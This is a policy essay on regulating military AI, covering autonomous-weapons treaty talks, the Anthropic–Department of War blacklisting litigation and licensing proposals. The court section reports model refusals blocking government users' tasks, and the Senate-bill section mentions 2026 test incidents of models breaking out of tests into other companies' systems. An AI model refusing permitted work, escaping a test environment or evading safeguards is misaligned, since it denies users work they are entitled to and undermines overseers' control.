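The department is expanding its drone forces quickly. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines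 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, and the planners intend to discuss its powers with legislators by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. Congress may therefore have less control over the command's early growth than the authorisation requirement suggests. The command's stated mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply, so weapons reviewers will be under pressure to keep up.

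### The expert text of 4 September

Some states want international rules for autonomous weapons. States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

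Many governments favour a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. The first tier would ban those that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are unpredictable. The second would allow others under conditions, such as limits on where and how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and many campaigners would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

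A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft possible elements of an agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, sets out prohibitions, requires enough control and human judgement to comply with the law, and covers measures to reduce risk and hold people accountable.

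The definition depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer could not escape the rules by calling an attack drone a surveillance drone. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, a drone that attacks it may fall outside the definition. If they give the drone only a category, such as "tanks", and it identifies which objects belong to that category, the definition covers it. In August the ICRC (2026) had called an earlier version of this definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

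Other parts of the text did become weaker. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, including human review of targets selected by AI. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that they revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and cut a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Each country had about ten lawyers in the closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes. Austria complained afterwards that the result was well below its expectations, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty.

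Turkey's explanation of its position shows how little the text would bind a reluctant state. By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", which was stronger than the wording in the January draft. Turkey said it understood "must" to reflect only the obligations each state already had. Turkey has not joined the Protocol, so on this reading it might have no duty to conduct reviews under Article 36. It also said that nothing in the report should affect research and industrial development, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

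### The Review Conference

The convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was to decide whether this text would lead to a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The United States preferred a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement, Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reported. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and had told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could greatly help in complying with it.

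Supporters of a treaty gave up one word after another to get an agreement. Løvold describes how the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

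The conference gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

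The Swiss have a point, because the experts now have an agreed text to build on, which they lacked three years ago. But the consensus rule still lets Russia or the United States block a binding protocol in 2028 for the same reasons as in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so firm support may be smaller.

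Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Governments also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still make them less acceptable, but its members would face the same pressure to leave.

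### Political declarations

States have found it easier to agree on promises that create no legal duties. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

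The United States launched its own political declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states joined. It calls for legal reviews of military AI, training for the people who use it, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such declarations can spread good practice among armies that want to follow it. They also cover a wider range of software than the Geneva talks, including decision aids. But support has fallen as the texts have become more specific, and a government that ignores its promise faces only criticism.

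### Is use the right thing to regulate?

These rules concern what armed forces acquire and how they fight, and place few limits on possession. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself unless the state has accepted that rule. The rules apply even less to a private company that holds a capability in peacetime, because it is neither a state nor a party to a conflict.

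The law affects the company more once a war begins. Employees who run the model in attacks may lose their civilian protection while they do so. The data centre that hosts it may become a lawful target, which could endanger hospitals that rely on the same machines. Managers who knowingly help an army commit war crimes can be prosecuted. A company might reasonably ask for a separate military data centre for these reasons, but none of these rules prevents it from building the model.

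There is a good argument against restricting possession. A ban on the model's abilities would take them from defenders too. An army with precise software may kill fewer civilians than one with only bombs. Commanders already know the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, which apply to any new technology without officials having to keep a list up to date. Even the September text, which defines autonomous weapons by capability, partly follows this reasoning, because a central prohibition applies to their use.

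This argument is strongest for weapons such as drones, where an army's officers give the orders and investigators can examine what the weapons hit. It is weaker for a capability that anyone can copy, because thieves and criminal groups will not review their weapons. It also does little about coercion, which can succeed without an attack. The UN Charter forbids threats of force, and the Protocol forbids threats meant mainly to terrorise civilians. But a government that simply lets its neighbour learn about the model's trials has probably broken neither rule, even if the neighbour gives way in a dispute.

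## Military contracts and the power to compel an AI company

A company that sells a model to an army can use the contract to forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over two such prohibitions, on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the department acted lawfully.

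### From the July 2025 contract to the March designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the military terms as less restrictive than those for ordinary customers. For example, they permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

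Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. After delivering the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a remark by someone involved.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy location records for millions of phones, but until recently it did not have enough analysts to compile a profile of every owner.

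On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order in effect regulated every AI company that wanted to sell to the department, and it required no vote in Congress or public consultation. Under such a clause, only the law and the military's own policies limit how it can use the AI, and the government's lawyers usually interpret both.

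Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating a company as too dangerous to use with forcing it to supply its product because the department needs it.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department gave itself six months to switch to other suppliers. It needed the time because the military used Claude in the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February.

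Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth used two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. A typical example is a router that secretly copies messages to a foreign intelligence service. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government had publicly used these powers only once before, in September 2025.

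| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law | A 2018 law |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Who can use it | The Department of War, for its national security systems | The head of an agency, for its information technology |
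| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court with jurisdiction |

Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither lets the department stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. Despite Hegseth's announcement, a firm that builds missiles for the army could still use Claude to manage its staff canteen.

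### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim about the section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February. By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude through a back door during an operation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

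The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Michael set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo, where he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech. She also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the decision was arbitrary. The record did not show that the department had considered any less intrusive measure.

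Lin did not order the department to use Claude. The ruling says that it may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

Four weeks later, on 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Its decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, relies on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

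Lin had examined the same incidents and found them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, and Amodei later assured the department that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in a war. But the appeal judges asked whether the department's concern was reasonable, and they gave the department more deference on national security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

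The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control skilfully. Under that reading, a supplier's motive doesn't matter, so a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk, just like one that hides spyware in it.

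Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's best answer is probably that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also disagrees with the dictionary reading, because Congress's discussions of the law describe a different kind of threat.

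### Speech or a contract dispute?

The courts disagree partly because the two statutes are worded differently. An American company that negotiates openly is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it is clearly included in "any person". MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government made a similar point after Lin's ruling, when it told the appeal court that the designations were separate actions.

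This does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and that the department had responded by giving it a contract. Because the department acted only after Anthropic rejected the new clause, the majority concluded that it was responding to the refusal rather than the campaigning. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. The two prohibitions had been in place throughout, and the department had still granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. In Lin's view, the situation had changed by late February because the argument had become public.

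Neither account is complete. The department's policy changed in January, which explains why it stopped tolerating the prohibitions. But a dispute over contract terms does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, or why Michael complained about the press in his memo. The department probably had both motives, and if so, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial factor in the department's decision, and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The appeal judges asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion.

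On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and no settlement had been reported.

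### The argument from the monopoly on force

The technology analyst Ben Thompson and the economics writer Noah Smith also defended the government's side with an argument that does not depend on either statute. They appealed to the state's monopoly on force, an idea usually traced to the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 described the state as the community that successfully claims the sole right to use legitimate physical force in its territory. The argument is that a state must have the final say over force, that the most capable AI models are becoming a form of force, and that a company that sets conditions on their military use takes part of that say for itself. Under this argument, the government may therefore override the conditions.

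Few people would dispute that a state needs the final say over force, but a company can decline to sell it a weapon without challenging that authority. Weber was concerned with who may use or authorise violence, and a company that refuses a sale does neither. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after its employees protested. The United States found other suppliers and kept its monopoly on force.

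Whether an AI model is a form of force depends on the model and the setting in which it is used. Maven is a form of force when it is part of an air force, but a chatbot that summarises procurement rules is not. If Claude is a form of force, a government should worry about the company's thousands of other customers at least as much as about two clauses in its own contract, which is a broader conclusion than the department wanted. Smith reasoned similarly and asked why governments do not regulate such models as weapons.

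A company's conditions take decisions away from the government only if the company can enforce them during an operation. Elon Musk exercised a veto of this kind in 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and the attack failed. Anthropic had no such veto over the copies of Claude it had delivered, because it could not reach them. The closest thing to a veto in the record is an offer that Anthropic made at a meeting in December 2025, according to Michael, to consider exceptions to its prohibitions if the department telephoned in real time. A commander has good reason to reject an arrangement like that. The danger is greater in the grid case, because the company keeps the weights on its own computers and could cut off the army's access during an attack.

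The government's most persuasive argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. However, voters also elect Congress, which has never voted on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. An executive official who puts a rule into contracts by memo is more accountable than a company setting its own policy, but by less than the argument suggests.

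Even if every premise is right, the government needs a lawful way to override the conditions. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, accepted that the department could cancel the contract but objected to the designation and joined a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that brief among many others. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also supported the company, as did former military leaders.

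### Veto, refusal to buy and punishment

This dispute mixed together three claims: that a company may not veto military operations, that a state may refuse to buy from the company, and that a state may punish it for refusing a contract term.

The claim about vetoes is sound if it means that a company should not be able to interrupt an operation it has agreed to support, but that does not mean a company must agree to support one. An army can deal with the risk of interruption by requiring, in the contract, a copy of the model on its own computers and long notice before the supplier withdraws.

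Nobody in the litigation disputed that the state may refuse to buy from a company. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers. In May the department signed agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

The courts disagreed only on the claim about punishment. Some measures that go beyond refusing to buy still protect military systems. If the department does not trust Claude, it has reason to keep contractors from building Claude into the systems they sell to the department, and section 4713 allows that. Forbidding those contractors to deal with Anthropic at all would not make any military system safer and is hard to see as anything but a penalty.

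A penalty can cost a company far more than a refusal to buy. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" of dollars, though Lin's orders prevented much of that loss. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. A company that can afford to lose a customer may not be able to afford a penalty that large, so it may accept terms it would otherwise have refused.

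### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the other law Hegseth threatened to use, is meant for compelling companies. Title I lets the president require a company to accept certain defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these "rated" orders a year, mostly for routine goods such as engine parts. Wilfully refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000.

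How far the government can use this power over an AI model depends on what it orders. An order for the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold to the military, on the existing terms, would be fairly ordinary. Ordering the same model without the two prohibitions would be harder to defend, because the rules for rated orders let a supplier reject an order from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would say that the prohibitions were among those terms. The government would reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and doesn't let a supplier decide how the military fights.

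An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would go further. The rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. But in 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold, though it was already preparing to make them. Anthropic might also argue that training a model to express different values is compelled speech, a question no court has decided.

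Compulsion is also awkward in practice. Inspectors can measure a lathe even if its maker built it unwillingly, but an AI model is harder to check. If the department really believed that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour, forcing the same engineers to train a new version would be a strange risk to take.

### Requisition and nationalisation

A government that does not want to depend on a company's cooperation might take the model itself. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. An older law on military service still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. That law refers to articles and materials, and it is unclear whether these include a file of model weights.

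The president cannot simply fill such gaps. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure two months later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. A president who seized a model's weights today would face the same objection and would need at least as strong a case for an emergency as Truman had.

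If Congress did authorise a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and model weights that a company keeps secret probably qualify. The government would also get less than it paid for, because weights capture a model at only one moment and open-weight rivals soon catch up. To keep its lead, the government would need the company's researchers, who could resign.

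Nationalising the whole company would at least give the government its research programme too. The United States ran its railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 because the private lines could not coordinate wartime traffic. More recently, the government has preferred partial ownership, such as the stake of about 10% it took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Supporters of public ownership can argue that officials answerable to voters should control a capability that could coerce other states, and that a public laboratory would have less commercial reason to rush. The main objection is that public ownership removes an independent company that could refuse the government's requests. For example, an agency that built its own surveillance model would have no supplier to object to its plans.

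In the grid case, nationalisation would settle who controls the model and end any risk of a private veto. The foreign country would be no safer, since the capability would belong entirely to the army most likely to use it. The hospitals might also lose access to the model if the army decided to keep it secret.

### Legal duties of Chinese companies

In China, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the authorities requisition civilian property, with compensation. Since 2021, companies have had to report newly discovered flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the state may learn of a flaw before most of the people at risk from it.

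These duties are broad, and outsiders can't tell how often officials invoke them. Article 8 of the intelligence law requires intelligence work to respect individuals' rights, but a company that relied on it would have no court independent of the Communist Party to hear its case. A Chinese developer may delay the work or do it poorly, but it is unlikely to publish its objections and then sue its country's defence ministry, as Anthropic did.

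Some American officials see this as a disadvantage for the United States, since a rival's army can count on its country's best companies. The rival's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with eight willing suppliers in about two months without compelling any of them. When a company refuses publicly, the government also learns things it might not otherwise, for example that a developer does not trust its own model to choose targets.

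### Contracts as a form of regulation

Contracts have advantages as a way to regulate military AI. The parties can agree on them in weeks, whereas a treaty takes years, and the people who draft contracts know what the model can do. Anthropic's terms restricted specific military uses that the EU's AI Act does not cover and that the states meeting in Geneva have not agreed to ban.

The main weakness of contractual limits is that they bind only the parties. When Anthropic kept its prohibitions, the department could buy from companies that did not insist on them, so the limits protected Americans only from surveillance by Claude. This also puts pressure on the company with the strictest terms, because it loses the business and the practice it objected to may go ahead anyway.

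Outsiders often cannot read military contracts. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said that it included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site later published. He was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, but the public could not tell who was right without the full contract. A company's own restrictions are also easy to drop quietly at renewal, and they end when the contract does.

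Enforcement also depends on the parties. If the military broke a term, Anthropic could complain, terminate the agreement or sue, but it would first have to discover the breach, and it could not see how the military used the model. A developer that provides remote access can detect more, but a military has good reason to refuse remote access for classified work, because the company's staff, and anyone who hacked its systems, could learn the military's plans from records of its requests.

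People outside the contract have even less protection. Suppose the company in the grid case agreed with its army that the model would never cut power to civilian hospitals abroad. If the army used the model to do it anyway, neither the hospitals nor their government could enforce the agreement. The company could, but it would have to sue its own government during a war to protect patients in an enemy country. The company and the army could also agree to delete the clause, even the day before the attack.

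### The October 2026 Senate bill

Congress could make some contract terms uniform by requiring them of every large supplier. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would apply to companies with AI deals with the Department of Defense worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

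The secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and any unauthorised access or sabotage. They would also have to report worrying behaviour by the models, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, to the department within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report a material flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

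These rules would fix one weakness of private contracts, which is that a supplier can avoid terms by negotiating harder than its rivals. The department might also have learned of the 2026 test incidents sooner under these rules. Breaking out of a test and entering another company's systems is the kind of model behaviour the bill describes, and several of the companies involved sell to the military.

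However, the reports would go only from the companies to the Pentagon. Gillibrand said that the department was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", but the reporting duties mostly concern what suppliers do. Neither suppliers nor the public would learn from the reports whether the army was using a model to choose targets or watch Americans. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary. The $100 million threshold could also exclude a small company with a dangerous model, and would cover the one in the grid case only if the army paid enough.

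## Licensing powerful models before release

A licensing law would make it illegal to build, hold or release a powerful model without permission. It would apply to every developer, unlike a contract, which binds only the companies that want the army's business. Governments already regulate medicines this way. A manufacturer has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can refuse approval without proving that the drug has hurt anyone.

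Support for licensing has risen and fallen. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. In the 2023–24 U.S. Congress, senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The Trump administration then opposed even state rules on frontier AI. As Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the debate shifted remarkably after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, most visibly within the administration.

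### Noah Smith's argument

Noah Smith made the case for treating AI as a weapon in March 2026, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. The essay also contains the argument from the state's monopoly on force, but this part concerns what the public may hold. It has five premises:

1. Governments limit the weapons that private people may own, and the limits get tighter as the weapons get more destructive.
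2. AI agents carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, so people can use them to do violence. They will soon be more powerful than any gun or tank.
3. Governments leave some dangerous machines, such as cars, in public hands because the economic benefits are so large.
4. Those benefits are not the real reason governments have left AI agents alone. The real reason is that nobody has yet used one in a catastrophic attack.
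5. Someone eventually will, and by then the damage could be enormous.

Smith frames the conclusion as a question, asking why we should not treat AI agents as we treat guns or tanks. Smith does not design a system for doing so, but complains that the public has these tools with no licensing, monitoring or central control.

The second premise is stronger for hacking than for Smith's main example, a teenager who uses an AI agent to obtain a deadly virus. The teenager would need a laboratory willing to make the virus and mail it. The fourth premise is a guess about governments' motives, and it does not settle the third. Even after an attack, the benefits of AI agents might justify leaving them available to the public. Smith compares AI to the airliners that terrorists flew into buildings in 2001. Governments responded to those attacks with stronger cockpit doors and stricter passenger screening,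 and they let airlines keep their aircraft.

### Guns, tanks and cars

Gun control depends on each gun being a separate object. In the United States, dealers need a federal licence and must check most buyers' backgrounds, and each new gun has a serial number. Since 1986, civilians have not been able to buy newly made machine guns, so the legal supply cannot grow. A similar freeze on AI models would be much harder to enforce, because someone who steals a model file can copy it for any number of users.

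Federal law allows Americans to own a tank with a working main gun, although Smith writes that they cannot. The owner must get approval and register the gun as a "destructive device", and each explosive shell needs its own registration. Some states forbid ownership entirely. Tanks are therefore a better example of licensing than of prohibition, and licensing works partly because few people want a tank and nobody needs one to run a business.

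Cars are closer to AI in their usefulness. A carmaker in the EU needs official approval for each type of car before selling it, while an American carmaker certifies its own cars and the regulator can order a recall if they turn out to be unsafe. Both systems license drivers separately. The American approach might be enough for many AI models offered only by remote access, because the developer could recall them. It fails for open weights, which nobody can recall, and for a defect that goes unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

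### The Atomic Energy Act

The nuclear precedent is more useful because American law went from prohibition to licensing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not build their own reactors.

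By the early 1950s, companies wanted to generate electricity from nuclear power, and President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors if they had a licence. The fuel remained government property until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The regulator continues to inspect licensed reactors and can suspend or revoke a licence. The act still forbids companies from owning nuclear weapons.

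The 1954 compromise let officials license reactors and prohibit bombs because the two are different things. An ordinary power reactor runs on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, far below weapons grade. In the grid case, however, the hospitals and the army use the same model weights. A regulator could license the hospitals' version with its safeguards, but anyone who removed them would have the army's version.

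A licensed reactor operator also keeps fuel accounts, but no similar record would reveal that someone had stolen a copy of a model's weights. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, a provision that has been the hardest part of the law to apply. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Model weights posted on the internet would spread much faster than that information did.

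Nuclear regulators know what they are licensing before it exists, because engineers can measure uranium's enrichment and calculate a reactor's output from its design. AI developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, and a new technique may later reveal abilities that the first tests missed. Regulators can consider those tests when licensing a model's release, but when licensing its development they have to rely on an indirect sign of its abilities, such as the amount of computing planned for training.

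### The executive order of 2 June 2026

No US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. The closest measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up two things within 60 days, by 1 August.

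One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to locate hidden submarines or greatly speed up targeting would not by itself qualify a model.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR Group, an earlier draft had 90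 days, and the cut was a minor win for the technology industry.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

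Lawyers doubted from the start that the scheme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it unusual for an intelligence agency to evaluate commercial AI, and warns that review windows and a class of trusted partners could become something companies feel they have to accept. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers.

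Outsiders can check little of how officials have carried out the order since August, because the benchmarks are secret. The public signs suggest growing pressure. In a mid-September letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements to let the government see their work, but called this inadequate without binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by early December the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States has something like licensing, but without a statute,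 published criteria or a right of appeal.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview before the order existed. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, let selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. By early June, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The programme needed no legislation, and the people who set its limits knew the model better than any official. Anthropic could also enforce those limits by closing accounts. But the programme bound only Anthropic. OpenAI had a model with similar hacking abilities within a month, so the defenders' head start depended partly on OpenAI's choices.

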